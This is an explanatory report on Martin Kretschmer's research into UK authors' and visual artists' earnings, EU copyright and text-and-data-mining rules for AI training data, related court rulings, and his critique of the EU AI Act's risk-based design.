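# Martin Kretschmer on copyright, AI training data and AI Act transparency

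## Kretschmer's evidence-based approach to copyright before generative AI

Martin Kretschmer, a professor of intellectual property law at the University of Glasgow, directs CREATe, a research centre on copyright and the creative economy. Internet Policy Review's profile *Prof Martin Kretschmer* lists a master's degree in law from the London School of Economics and a doctorate in philosophy from University College London. From 2000 to 2012 he ran a centre for intellectual property policy at Bournemouth University. According to the University of Glasgow's page *Professor Martin Kretschmer*, three UK research councils, covering the humanities, engineering and the social sciences, set up CREATe in 2012 with an initial focus on copyright law. Since 2024 the Arts and Humanities Research Council has funded it as national research infrastructure. CREATe aims to produce open research that policymakers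 can use.

Much of Kretschmer's recent work concerns the use of copyright works to train AI models. He approaches the subject with habits formed over some two decades of measuring things that copyright lawyers mostly argue about, above all what writers and artists earn.

### What copyright covers

Copyright gives the maker of an original work, such as a novel, a photograph or a film, control over certain uses of it for a limited time. It does not cover facts or information as such, so anyone may reuse the temperatures in a weather report, though not the article around them.

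Copying is the use that matters most for digital technology. Lawyers call the owner's control over copies the right of reproduction, and EU law defines it very broadly. CREATe's project page *EU copyright law in relation to AI training models* explains that any digital copy can infringe, whether it is temporary or permanent, whole or partial, direct or indirect. Loading a text onto a computer makes a copy, unlike reading it in a printed book. A researcher who wants software to analyse a million articles will normally have to copy them all first, and needs a legal basis for each copy.

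One such basis is a licence, which is permission from the copyright owner, usually for a fee and on conditions. Another is an exception, a rule that permits a use without the owner's permission, such as quoting a few lines in a book review. Uses that no exception covers need a licence, so much of copyright politics is a dispute over how far exceptions should extend.

A novelist typically owns the copyright in a book at first, then signs a contract that transfers it, or licenses it exclusively, to a publisher in return for an advance, a royalty on sales, or a single fee (a "buy-out"). The publisher is then in practice the rightholder, and the contract determines how much the author receives when somebody pays for a new use of the book. Stronger copyright could therefore enrich publishers and leave writers no better off, which is one reason to ask the writers. Their answers later became part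 of CREATe's case for a separate right to remuneration. CREATe's response to a UK government consultation, *Copyright and AI* (2025), also distinguishes authors, artists and performers, whom it treats as "creatives", from publishers and producers, whom it treats as intermediaries.

### Evidence in place of lobbyists' examples

Kretschmer sets out his method most fully in *Copyright Law and the Lifecycle of Machine Learning Models* (2024), written with the copyright scholars Margoni and Oruç. The paper describes how legal research on a new technology usually proceeds. The lawyer picks the relevant area of law, analyses its concepts, and tests the result on a few constructed scenarios. Kretschmer and his co-authors object that these scenarios may come through trade bodies that formed in a different context, and so carry old disputes into debates about new technology. They warn that policy may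 end up "anecdotally driven by examples that surface through lobbying processes". The most prominent examples when they wrote were ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney.

They propose to describe first and classify afterwards. In 2020, after consulting scientists and technology companies, they chose three settings in which people were already using machine learning, and used public documents and expert comments to work out what happened to the data at each step. They did most of this between October 2020 and July 2021, well before ChatGPT existed. They also held a review workshop during the project and updated the cases in September 2023. The early date is an advantage because the headlines of 2023 could not have influenced the choice of cases.

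Kretschmer and his co-authors acknowledge that their three cases may not be typical of a fast-moving field. They compare their task to fact-finding in a court, where someone has to settle on one version of events before the law can apply. Another possible weakness is that companies helped to choose the cases, which gave them a little of the influence the method is meant to exclude.

CREATe has tried to make the same approach available to others through Copyright Evidence, an online catalogue that the Berlin arts centre HKW's profile *Martin Kretschmer* (2019) calls an open platform for empirical research. Each study has a page in a standard format that lists its funder, the industry and country it covers, how the researchers collected their data, the sample size, the findings, and the policy implications the researchers draw. The entry *Kretschmer, Bently, Singh and Cooper (2011)*, for example,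 covers a survey of visual artists. A civil servant who hears a claim about artists' contracts can quickly find that it rests on 628 replies. The standard format makes studies easier to compare but does not improve their quality, so readers must still judge whether a sample is large enough.

Kretschmer has also used quantitative methods to study courts and regulators. In a 2020 blog post, *New empirical research on Intellectual Property Litigation and Platform Regulation*, he announced a conference with quantitative studies of intellectual property cases in the English courts and the Court of Justice of the European Union. The conference's second theme, the regulation of online platforms, was part of a research programme on intellectual property and regulation. He led that programme for the Creative PEC, a policy centre, from 2018 to 2023, according to its profile *Martin Kretschmer*. In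 2022 he published *The emergence of platform regulation in the UK*, subtitled "an empirical-legal study", with Ula Furgał and Philip Schlesinger. An earlier policy brief by the same team used the phrase "mapping an emergent regulatory field". He and Schlesinger have since turned to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which UK regulators coordinate their work on digital services.

### What writers earn

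The largest body of evidence is a series of surveys of UK authors, funded by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS). ALCS collects fees for uses that individual authors could not practically license, such as photocopying, and shares the money among its members. It therefore has the addresses of most professional writers in the country.

Kretschmer designed the questionnaire and ran the first round in 2006 with the economist Philip Hardwick. Johanna Gibson, Phillip Johnson and Gaetano Dimita of Queen Mary University of London repeated it in 2014. CREATe ran the next two rounds and reported them in *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2018* (Kretschmer, Azqueta Gavaldon and colleagues, 2019) and *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022).

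Under copyright law, anyone who writes an email with some originality is an author, so the surveys need a narrower definition. They focus mainly on "primary occupation authors", who spend at least half of their working time writing. About half of the respondents in each round qualify. The table gives this group's median income from self-employed writing. The last column gives the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone earns the same) to 1 (one person earns everything).

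| Survey | Tax year covered | Members contacted | Replies | Median, in cash | Median, in 2021 pounds | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2004/05 | 19,500 | 1,334 | £12,330 | £17,608 | 0.63 |
| 2014 | 2012/13 | about 35,000 | 1,477 | £11,000 | £12,455 | 0.69 |
| 2018 | 2016/17 | about 50,000 | 2,696 complete (5,521 started) | £10,497 | £11,329 | 0.71 |
| 2022 | 2020/21 | 58,260 | 2,759, some partial | £7,000 | £7,000 | 0.70 |

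Between the last two rounds, the median fell by a third in cash terms, from £10,497 to £7,000. To adjust for inflation, Thomas and colleagues convert the earlier figure to 2021 pounds, which gives £11,329 and makes the fall 38.2%. ALCS was still quoting this percentage in September 2026, in *Our response to the Freelancer Champion appointments*, a statement on the government's new representatives for freelancers.

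But 2020/21 was the first full year of the pandemic. The 2022 questionnaire also asked about 2019/20, a tax year that ended two weeks after the first lockdown began. The median for that year was £8,000, or £8,207 in 2021 pounds, so £3,122 of the £4,329 fall came before Covid could do much damage. That earlier fall, 28% in three years, is still steep and is the better measure of the long-term trend.

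The estimated fall in authors' real incomes depends on how inflation is adjusted for. The 2018 report gives a median fall of 42% between 2006 and 2018, but applying the 2022 report's adjustment to the same two cash medians gives 36%. Incomes clearly fell, but stating the fall as 42% is more precise than the data justify. The 2018 report's summary also mistakenly gives 49% as the real fall in average (mean) earnings. Its tables show that 49% is the fall in the median for all respondents, including occasional writers. Using the report's own price adjustment, the mean fell by about a third.

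Earnings from writing are extremely unequal. In 2018 the top tenth of writers earned about 70% of the total. Kretschmer and colleagues attribute this to readers choosing books that other people read, so that success brings more success: "Nobody wants to read books no one else reads." The 2022 report puts the top tenth's share at 47%, but that figure is not comparable with the 70% because it covers total individual income, including wages from other jobs. Among primary occupation authors, the Gini coefficient for writing income hardly changed between the two rounds.

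Most of these people do not live on their writing. In the 2022 survey, the median household income of a primary occupation author was £45,000, more than six times the median writing income. Thomas and colleagues describe this as a "household subsidy". The share of primary occupation authors who earned all their individual income from writing fell from 40% in 2006 to 28% in 2018 and 19% in 2022.

### What visual artists earn

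The Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which does for visual artists roughly what ALCS does for writers, commissioned a parallel pair of surveys. For the first, *Copyright contracts and earnings of visual creators* (2011), Kretschmer, Singh and colleagues wrote to 293 photographers and illustrators with credits in the national press and to about 5,500 artists on the DACS mailing list. About 11% (628) replied. In 2009/10 the median photographer earned £15,000, the median illustrator £15,723 and the median fine artist £10,000, against a national median wage of £21,320. The Gini coefficient was 0.59, compared with 0.36 for the UK working population.

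Kretschmer and colleagues found less change in artists' contracts than many in the trade expected, given the common belief that publishers were taking ever more rights in the digital age. In the survey, 61% said that demands to transfer copyright were about the same as ten years before, and 71% said the same about the practice of naming the artist. Half of the fine artists thought their bargaining position had improved, while half of the photographers thought theirs had worsened. Kretschmer and colleagues called the picture "equivocal", a conclusion of limited use to the society that received it, which campaigns for artists.

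The follow-up was much gloomier. A team led by Amy Thomas and Arthur Ehlinger, with Kretschmer among the authors, surveyed 1,451 artists. The summary in CREATe's *New Report* (2024) gives a median self-employed income of £12,500 for those whose main occupation is art, a real fall of 47.5% between 2010 and 2023. The median was £7,500 for women and £3,750 for disabled artists. Inflation accounts for more than half of the headline fall: the University of Glasgow's *Research into artists' earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities* (2024) gives the 2010 median as £16,000, so in cash the drop was about 22%. (The same press release calls it a "40% decrease", which fits neither calculation.)

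### How far the surveys can be trusted

These findings depend on who responded. No more than 7% of the members contacted completed the questionnaire in any round of the authors' survey, and the 2022 median of £7,000 is based on 588 people. Respondents selected themselves, so writers whose income had just collapsed may be overrepresented and those who had given up writing underrepresented. The 2006 survey was sent out on paper, while the 2018 and 2022 surveys were online, and both later reports acknowledge that it is impossible to be certain who had the link.

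ALCS's records of payments to its members provide one good independent check on the survey. In 2017 the median payment was £143 and the mean £385, whereas respondents to the 2018 survey reported a median of £170 and a mean of £714 from ALCS. Kretschmer and colleagues conclude that the survey reached too few of the lowest earners. If so, median earnings across the whole membership are probably even lower than the survey medians.

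ALCS had three times as many members on its mailing list in 2022 as in 2006. If the newcomers earned less than existing members, median income would fall over time even if no individual writer's income did. The 2018 report offers two pieces of evidence against this explanation. ALCS's payment records show growth among writers at every level of earnings, and the average respondent had been in the profession for about twenty years, up from sixteen in 2006, so beginners had not come to dominate the sample. The main defence, though, is that the reports compare like with like by tracking primary occupation authors separately from the changing mass of occasional writers. This helps a good deal but does not settle the matter, because the group is defined by share of working time, so it includes a semi-retired person who works ten hours a week and writes for six of them. The 2022 report's comparison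 of median writing income with a full-time minimum wage also needs care, because many in the group do not write full time.

Thomas and colleagues advise caution with any survey that does not follow the same people over time. They apply no statistical weights because the true population of authors is unknown. They find the lower response in 2022 hard to explain, but suggest "survey fatigue" as one possibility and note that most people who opened the questionnaire finished it. In its note on the artists' survey, CREATe adds that the method cannot count the creators in a country and aims only at a representative sample of professionals. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't as easily explain a fall in every round, despite changes of research team and survey technique.

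Kretschmer objects to policy made by lobbying, but two organisations that lobby, DACS and ALCS, have commissioned his research. DACS used the 2024 findings to support a manifesto that asks, among other things, for AI regulation that guarantees artists payment and control. The reports state that the research was independent, and Thomas and colleagues say that ALCS does not control the analysis. Better evidence of independence is that some findings were unhelpful to the sponsors, such as the "equivocal" picture of 2011 and the 2018 result on buy-outs. Many in the sector believed that buy-outs were spreading, but the 2018 result was that 31% of primary occupation authors had signed one, down from 46% in 2014. The 2022 report says that buy-outs rose again, from 25% to 32%, but its starting figure for 2018 does not match the 31% in the earlier report, so the rise may come from counting different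 groups.

The surveys cannot show why incomes fell. The 2006 round also covered German writers, who work under a different copyright law, but later rounds did not, so the series cannot be used to compare trends under the two laws. It also has no comparison group of writers without the internet. The wording is sometimes stronger than the data support, as when the 2018 report calls the fall a strong indicator of a "seismic shift" in the market. The same passage names technological change and the gig economy only as possible explanations for others to investigate. Elsewhere, Kretschmer and colleagues are careful about cause and effect. They report that writers with an agent earned £46,879 on average in 2018 and those without one £17,780, but note that agents may raise earnings or may simply prefer clients who already earn well. They also point to a plausible mechanism in the contracts. The share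 of primary occupation authors who reported receiving advances fell from 82% in 2006 to 69% in 2018, which moves the risk of a failed book from the publisher to the writer.

Generative AI cannot explain any of the fall in authors' earnings, because the 2022 survey's earnings data end in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The artists' survey covers earnings up to 2023, which is recent enough to show an early effect, and the artists interviewed worried about AI companies training on their work without permission. But Thomas and Ehlinger warned in CREATe's summary against attributing the decline to AI, and named the pandemic and Brexit as causes. More than half of the artists said demand for their work had changed after Brexit, and nearly all of those said it had changed for the worse.

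## How copyright law applies to each stage of machine learning, 2020 to 2024

In the EU, whether an AI company needs an artist's permission to train on her pictures depends mainly on two directives. The 2001 directive gives rightholders a broad reproduction right and lists the exceptions to it. The 2019 directive added two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large collections of text, images or data to find patterns. In *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, Margoni and Kretschmer (2022) criticised the design of those exceptions. Their 2024 article on the lifecycle of machine learning, with Oruç as third author, examined how the law applies at each stage of real projects. CREATe lists both as outputs of one EU-funded project that ran from 2020 to 2022.

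### What EU law permits

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has broadly interpreted the reproduction right in Article 2 of the 2001 directive. Margoni and Kretschmer point out that eleven consecutive words can be original enough for protection, and that the right covers copies in the cache memory of a computer or a satellite decoder.

A separate EU right covers databases. Anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can for fifteen years stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, and further substantial investment can renew the term. Investment in creating the data does not count. The right may protect a list of prices as a collection even if copyright does not.

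Three exceptions matter for machine learning.

| Exception | Who may use it | Purpose | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1), 2001 directive | Anyone | Temporary copying within a technical process | The copy is transient or incidental, essential to the process, serves a lawful use or a network transmission, and has no independent economic significance |
| Article 3, 2019 directive | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | TDM for scientific research | Lawful access; contracts cannot override the exception |
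| Article 4, 2019 directive | Anyone | TDM for any purpose | Lawful access; the rightholder has not opted out |

Article 5(1) dates from the early web, when legislators had to legalise the copies a browser makes of every page it displays. It suits machine learning poorly because it does not cover permanent copies, and researchers must keep their data if they want others to check their results. Kretschmer and colleagues put a question mark beside it in their diagram of the law, but they do not dismiss it, because the CJEU has applied it to commercial services that extract information from newspapers. It might help a developer who cannot rely on Article 4 because a rightsholder has opted out.

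Lawful access means that whoever mines a work must already be entitled to read or view it. To opt out of Article 4, a rightholder must reserve the use expressly and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". One common method is robots.txt, a file where a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

### The case against relying on exceptions

Margoni and Kretschmer argue that a well-designed copyright law would need no exception for text and data mining (TDM). Under international treaties and CJEU case law, copyright does not protect facts, which are what TDM extracts. But because a program must copy whole articles to reach the facts, the owner of the articles gains control over facts that copyright was never supposed to cover. Margoni and Kretschmer compare the work to a container whose content is free but can't be used without also using the container.

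In their view, an exception makes this worse because lawyers read exceptions strictly, so a narrow permission for text and data mining (TDM) confirms that all other mining needs the owner's consent. The EU could instead have declared that extracting facts from a protected work does not infringe. It took that approach in Article 14 of the same directive, which provides that digitising public-domain art creates no new rights. Other countries have been more permissive. The United States relies on its flexible fair use doctrine, and Japan has an exception that allows TDM for any purpose.

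The definition of TDM adds to the problem because it covers "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form", which includes nearly all modern machine learning. Legislators had mainly considered publishers' licensing income and researchers' needs, and Margoni and Kretschmer argue that they ended up with "a property-right approach to the regulation of AI". A newspaper that wants to mine online archives to check facts does not qualify for Article 3. Small firms that cannot afford licences may train on older, cheaper and more biased data, or buy models trained abroad on data that nobody can inspect. Margoni and Kretschmer do welcome the new rules' permission to keep copies for later verification, because access to training data helps outsiders look for errors and bias.

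These predictions are plausible, but Margoni and Kretschmer give little evidence of how often developers make such choices. They also overstate the law when they say that everyone outside research must obtain authorisation to develop AI. Article 4 permits mining until a rightholder objects, a change of default that they themselves call "important, but not sufficient".

A bigger difficulty is that their example of machine learning, a system that tells cats from dogs, doesn't represent a language model that can reproduce a song's lyrics. Such a model has kept some of the song's expression as well as information. The image system keeps a statistical abstraction after training and no longer uses the pictures, so it is easy to accept that training extracted only information from them.

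### What developers copy at each stage

In the 2024 article, Kretschmer and colleagues examined three settings: research on short-term letting that used Airbnb data, large language models, and systems that moderate images online. They chose these settings to cover both scientific and industrial purposes, and both text and images. In each, they looked for legally relevant copies at four stages, which they call collecting, organising, training and deploying.

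Collection usually means scraping, in which a program opens web pages, extracts the items it needs, transforms them and saves them as a structured dataset. Housing researchers scrape descriptions, reviews, prices and locations from letting sites. Developers of language models seem to collect the whole public internet. For images, developers can use open collections such as ImageNet, which has over 14 million labelled pictures, or the 400 million image-caption pairs that the German non-profit LAION released in 2021. Much of this material is under copyright, and saving it is clearly reproduction.

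Organising the data produces further copies, often altered ones. Developers convert PDFs into plain text, split the text into small units (tokenisation), and may reduce words to their stems or dictionary forms. They resize images, convert them to greyscale, and crop, rotate or flip them to enlarge the dataset. For some projects, people also add labels by hand. Copyright law may treat such changes as adaptation, which can need permission separately from copying.

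In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the model predicts or classifies the data well. The finished model is a permanent file. Developers cannot simply delete one book from it, and if a court ordered the book's removal, they might have to train the whole model again. At deployment, users supply new data and the model produces a translation, a chatbot's answer or an image classification. Kretschmer and colleagues would apply the traditional infringement test here, which is whether the output is too similar to a particular work. In image moderation, deployment can also produce new training data, because human reviewers decide the uncertain cases and their decisions are used in further training.

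The emphasis on collecting and organising is useful because public argument had concentrated on what chatbots produce. It also exposes a bad incentive to destroy evidence. According to a remark at the project's 2021 workshop, some legal departments told commercial developers to "mine everything and then destroy the training material", because infringement would be hard to prove from the model alone. The remark doesn't show how common this advice was, but the reasoning is sound enough to make it believable.

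### Lawful access and the Airbnb data

The letting case shows how Article 3's conditions work in practice. Suppose a university team wants to know whether holiday lets are pushing out long-term tenants. The team is a research organisation with a scientific purpose, and no contract can remove its right to mine material it has lawful access to. Airbnb's terms of service, as Kretschmer and colleagues read them in September 2023, banned scraping and bots. Airbnb also had an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data directly, but opened it only to certain hosts and business partners. Such sites often block addresses that send too many requests.

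Article 3 does not oblige a platform such as Airbnb to give anyone access to its data. If the platform grants access, it cannot forbid text and data mining (TDM) or charge extra for it. As Kretschmer and colleagues write, "Access implies TDM. No access implies no TDM." Where only one company holds the data, a researcher it refuses cannot get the data elsewhere, so the refusal works much like an opt-out, although Article 3 contains none. Under Article 4, a rightholder can let people read a work and still reserve mining, whereas under Article 3, granting access also means permitting mining.

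Even the ban on charging extra for mining is easy to get around. A company can offer basic API access that allows a few simple queries and sell a premium version to those who need more. Article 3 lets rightholders protect the security of their networks, and it is hard to tell whether a limit on queries is a security measure or a disguised charge for mining.

This argument is most convincing for data behind a login, a paywall or an API. Under the preamble to the 2019 directive, content that is freely available online counts as lawfully accessible, so a university could argue that a ban on scraping does not bind it when it copies public listings. But that defence depends on the listings being protected by copyright or the database right. Kretschmer and colleagues cite the CJEU's 2015 ruling in a case that the airline Ryanair brought against a price-comparison site. The court held that where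 neither right applies, the safeguards in those laws do not apply either, and the owner may restrict use by contract. If that reasoning holds for listings, a researcher could be worse off copying unprotected prices than protected text.

In the two published studies that the article describes, researchers obtained their data from third parties. A study of holiday rentals in Corsica used data from AirDNA, a US-based commercial service that appears to have a business relationship with Airbnb. A study of New York used data from Inside Airbnb, a public-interest project that scrapes the site without permission and apparently relies on US law. Two examples cannot establish a trend, but they fit the authors' expectation that European research will rely on more permissive laws.

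### The prediction of a fully licensed market

Kretschmer and colleagues expect commercial AI to move towards licences. They expect rightholders to opt out under Article 4, or put their material behind paywalls, and sell access to well-organised collections. AI firms will buy because unlicensed training in the EU is "currently risky, and will remain so for the foreseeable future". The sellers will be major publishers, picture agencies and others with large catalogues. Unlike big AI companies, most new European firms cannot afford their prices. Research may also suffer, since a newspaper group could withdraw its archive from a library to sell it to an AI company.

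Writers and artists will gain little from such a market, according to the 2024 article, because each work is a minute part of what a model learns from. If a developer paid £1 billion for training data of ten trillion tokens, a novel of 100,000 words (roughly 130,000 tokens) would earn about £13, before the publisher took its share. Real licences need not pay by length, and a scarce or specialised archive may earn much more. But the article's description of the likely payments as "largely symbolic" seems about right for most individual authors. An artist who opts out gets control but no income, and if many opt out, models may lose quality and diversity.

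Collective licensing would replace millions of small negotiations with a single deal. Collecting societies already license photocopying this way, and a mandatory scheme for AI could stop individual owners from holding up new firms. Kretschmer and colleagues doubt that any one body could assemble enough rights in text, images, sound and film, and they found no working model that could handle such tiny payments cheaply.

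The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben has instead proposed a levy that providers of generative AI would pay to the social and cultural funds of collecting societies, to support human literary and artistic work. The levy draws on equitable remuneration, a legal right to fair payment that authors and performers keep after transferring their copyright. No one would need to trace which works a model had used, and publishers could not take the money by contract. Kretschmer and colleagues find the proposal attractive but bureaucratically difficult, because levies often lead to litigation over who pays and who receives them. They leave open whether it would be efficient.

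A recent case bears on whether EU law would allow such a payment. A 2022 Belgian law gives authors and performers a right to payment from streaming and content-sharing platforms. They cannot waive or transfer this right, and collecting societies exercise it for them. Google, Spotify and other companies challenged the law. The CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports that Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the court), found on 19 November 2026 that EU law does not in principle rule out such a right. He thought that some details of the Belgian law breach EU law, particularly the freedom to provide services, and that rightholders must remain able to permit uses free of charge. The case does not concern AI, and Senftleben's levy would pay funds, not individuals, but the opinion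 suggests that the details of such a payment would face more serious legal obstacles than the principle.

### How the analysis compares with later rulings

The courts ruled on these questions only after the 2024 article appeared. The first decision concerned LAION, which had downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check that it matched its caption. In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that the download was a reproduction, which was covered by Germany's version of Article 3 but not by the temporary-copy exception. It treated building a dataset as research even though companies could later train on the dataset. The Hamburg appeal court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and allowed him to take the case to the Federal Court of Justice. It also accepted Article 4 as a defence, because the agency's ban on automated copying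 was written in ordinary prose, which was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021.

This supports the article's account of collection, including the doubts it raises about Article 5(1). It also shows that the research exception can reach further into commercial AI than the article's pessimistic forecast for research suggests. However, the agency had left the image on an open page, so the court did not have to consider a company that refuses access.

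GEMA v OpenAI concerned the model itself. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model's parameters contained copies of the lyrics. The court said the TDM exception could cover the copying needed to assemble training data, but not these stored copies, because they went beyond analysis. OpenAI could appeal this first-instance judgment.

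The ruling is hard to reconcile with the diagram at the end of the 2024 article, in which Kretschmer and colleagues label part of the process "probability calculus" and "no reproduction". If the label refers to the finished model, the Munich court rejected it, at least for texts that a model can recite. If it refers to training, it goes further than the article's own legal analysis, under which acts of training need authorisation even when the copies are temporary and incidental. The label reflects a common view of how models work. Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case* attributes a similar argument to Google, which says that its Gemini chatbot stores no articles and generates text by probabilistic modelling. But a set of probabilities can be precise enough to reproduce a whole verse. Legal commentators in Verfassungsblog (2025) call this memorisation and consider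 it reasonable to argue that a model may itself be a copy.

If a model contains a protected work, the copyright owner can object to the model's distribution no matter where the model was trained. The developer then has to deal with the difficulty of removing one work from a finished model.

Google made its argument in Like Company v Google, the first case on generative AI to reach the CJEU. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, alleges that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Budapest court asked whether training involves reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. The Wolters Kluwer commentary *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the training question hugely important but its link to the facts "spurious at best".

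Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, largely agreed on 3 November. He advised the court to reject the training questions as hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles, but he answered them anyway. In his view, using works to train a language model involves reproduction, and he addressed both data preparation and training itself. That contradicts the diagram if its label refers to training. According to the CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he concluded that the TDM exception generally permits this use.

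Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes the limits Szpunar sets. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get around technical barriers, and they must respect opt-outs. A robots.txt file is a valid opt-out, and terms of service may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. Rightholders would check compliance using the training-data summary that the AI Act requires.

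Szpunar's approach to chatbot answers is close to the article's. Facts in the news remain free to use, but an answer may infringe if it recognisably reuses a news story's wording, and reuses so much of it that the reader no longer needs the original. He also deals with the copies a chatbot makes when it fetches a page to answer a question, which the article barely discusses.

His opinion does not bind the judges, who had set no date for judgment when he delivered it. He describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional. He also warns against drawing overly broad conclusions from the opinion, as the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati notes in Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026). If the court adopts his views on training, unlicensed training in the EU will be less risky than Kretschmer and colleagues expected. Developers could use any lawfully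 accessible work whose owner had not objected, so the market would not be "fully licensed". But a simple, reliable opt-out would also make it easier for large publishers to withhold their catalogues and sell them, and the prediction relies on publishers doing this.

Some evidence supports this. Rosati's 2026 study with an international federation of collecting societies found a growing market in training licences. Over nine in ten respondents to its survey of member organisations said generative AI had already reduced earnings, though these organisations have an interest in saying so. A separate question is whether an opt-out gives publishers enough power to demand payment. Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, which no competition authority has established.

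## Liability and disclosure of training data under the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

Copyright law determines whether a developer may copy a work for training. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mainly a product-safety law, but it also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In November 2023, while negotiators were still working on the text, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) argued that the Act's basic design was wrong. Martin Kretschmer's co-authors were Tobias Kretschmer, a professor of strategy, Alexander Peukert, a professor of civil law, and Christian Peukert, who works on digitisation and innovation. The four are unrelated despite their shared surnames.

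They begin by arguing that since the 1990s, legislators have mostly let digital firms launch first and face liability later, once the firms knew of something illegal. A website that hosts users' posts, for example, must remove unlawful ones after a complaint but need not look for them in advance. Lawyers call this ex post liability, as opposed to ex ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs. Legislators reserved strict ex ante control for exceptional technologies such as nuclear power and human cloning, until the AI Act extended it to software with thousands of ordinary uses.

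### The risk categories and two objections

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk. It banned a few practices, such as subliminal manipulation and social scoring by public authorities. It allowed "high-risk" systems, including those in medical devices, recruitment and policing, only if firms managed the risks throughout a system's life and passed a conformity assessment before sale. Other systems faced general product-safety rules and voluntary codes. After ChatGPT appeared, the Council and the Parliament each wanted a further category for models with many uses. The final Act kept the original tiers, added more bans, and put general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter.

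The proposal also required training data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer and colleagues object that this conflicts with basic statistics. To find every error in a dataset, developers need a complete or representative one to compare it with, which they lack. "Complete" is also ambiguous, since it could mean one fact about everybody or every fact about one person. Some data are out of reach because of paywalls, privacy law or copyright. Even a perfect dataset goes out of date as the world changes, and retraining a large model may cost a firm more than it gains.

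They also point out that some errors matter more than others. If a lender collects data only at certain hours, it misses everyone who is offline then, and its credit scores will be biased. Random lens flare in photographs only makes results less accurate, which matters for a self-driving car but much less for a tool whose suggestions a person reviews.

This is a good argument against the Commission's wording, but the Council and the Parliament had already softened that wording in their drafts. Article 10 of the final Act requires data to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible", in view of the system's purpose. That answers most of the statistical objection, though regulators and courts must still decide how much effort is enough.

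The other objection concerns Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Kretschmer and his co-authors doubt that such oversight works. Many systems produce too many results for anyone to check, and a sample will often miss rare but serious failures. People may also react too slowly to prevent harm. Reviewing content has damaged moderators' mental health, and research suggests that people are poor judges of whether an algorithm works. Experts might do better, but they are expensive and would find the work dull.

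These points are strong objections to having people review a chatbot's answers. They are weaker when an official decides on a welfare claim, because the official has time to look at the case, and being able to overrule the software matters more than speed. The final Act kept the duty of human oversight but made it proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context. Deployers, the firms that put a system to use, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

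### The liability matrix

Kretschmer and his co-authors would replace the high-risk rules with liability for harmful results, divided between developer and deployer. The division depends on whether a system needs continual updating after release and on the source of any problem with its data. They call a data problem exogenous if it arises independently of what the developer or users do, and endogenous if it arises from behaviour, as when users try to game the system.

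| Source of the data problem | One-shot deployment | Continuous deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous, such as missing data or a change in the world | Developer | Developer |
| Endogenous, such as manipulation by users | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Their one-shot example is a camera system that reads licence plates at a car park. Plates rarely change, so the developer can train the system once. If a country introduces a new plate design, the developer must supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator bears the loss because they should have guarded against it.

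The example of a continuously deployed system is a chatbot such as Bing AI, which needs fresh data and learns from its users. If it performs badly in a language that barely appears in standard training texts, the developer is liable and has a reason to invest in better data. If users feed it biased material to distort its answers, the developer and the company that runs the chatbot are jointly liable. That company may be unable to change the model, and the developer cannot retrain it for every complaint, so a quick remedy requires both to act. For such systems, both would have a duty to correct unlawful results quickly, and the developer could not pass this duty to its customers by contract.

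The matrix suits these examples better than some others. Its endogenous row includes underinvestment in data by developers who face little competition, so the deployer of a one-shot system is liable for the developer's decision. A similar problem arises if a developer trains an image classifier on pirated photographs. The fault is the developer's own, so it is not exogenous, but blaming the deployer makes little sense. Ordinary copyright law would still apply to the developer, independently of the matrix.

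For open-source models, liability would fall "first and foremost" on the deployer who adapts the model for a particular purpose. Kretschmer and his co-authors think that openness can make models safer because outsiders find and fix faults, as they have in web browsers and operating systems, though they admit in a note that the comparative evidence is scarce. The rule would protect volunteers who could not survive a lawsuit. But a small firm that adapts a large company's open model could also be liable for gaps in the original training data, a liability the matrix otherwise assigns to the developer.

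### Irreparable harm, proof and payment

A duty to correct errors quickly helps later users but does little for a patient whom a faulty diagnostic system has already injured. Kretschmer and colleagues concede that society may prohibit some AI systems in advance, and that some applications may carry risks like those of nuclear technology. This concession doesn't cover systems such as medical devices, which are too useful to ban but can do damage that money cannot undo. The case for checks before sale is strongest for these systems, and the paper doesn't really answer it.

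Liability also deters a firm only up to the amount it can lose. A start-up with €1 million in assets has no more to lose from a claim for €100 million than from one for €1 million. Compulsory insurance could help, but the paper does not discuss it. The paper raises the opposite concern, which is also reasonable, that heavy liability for developers favours large firms because they can bear the legal risk more easily.

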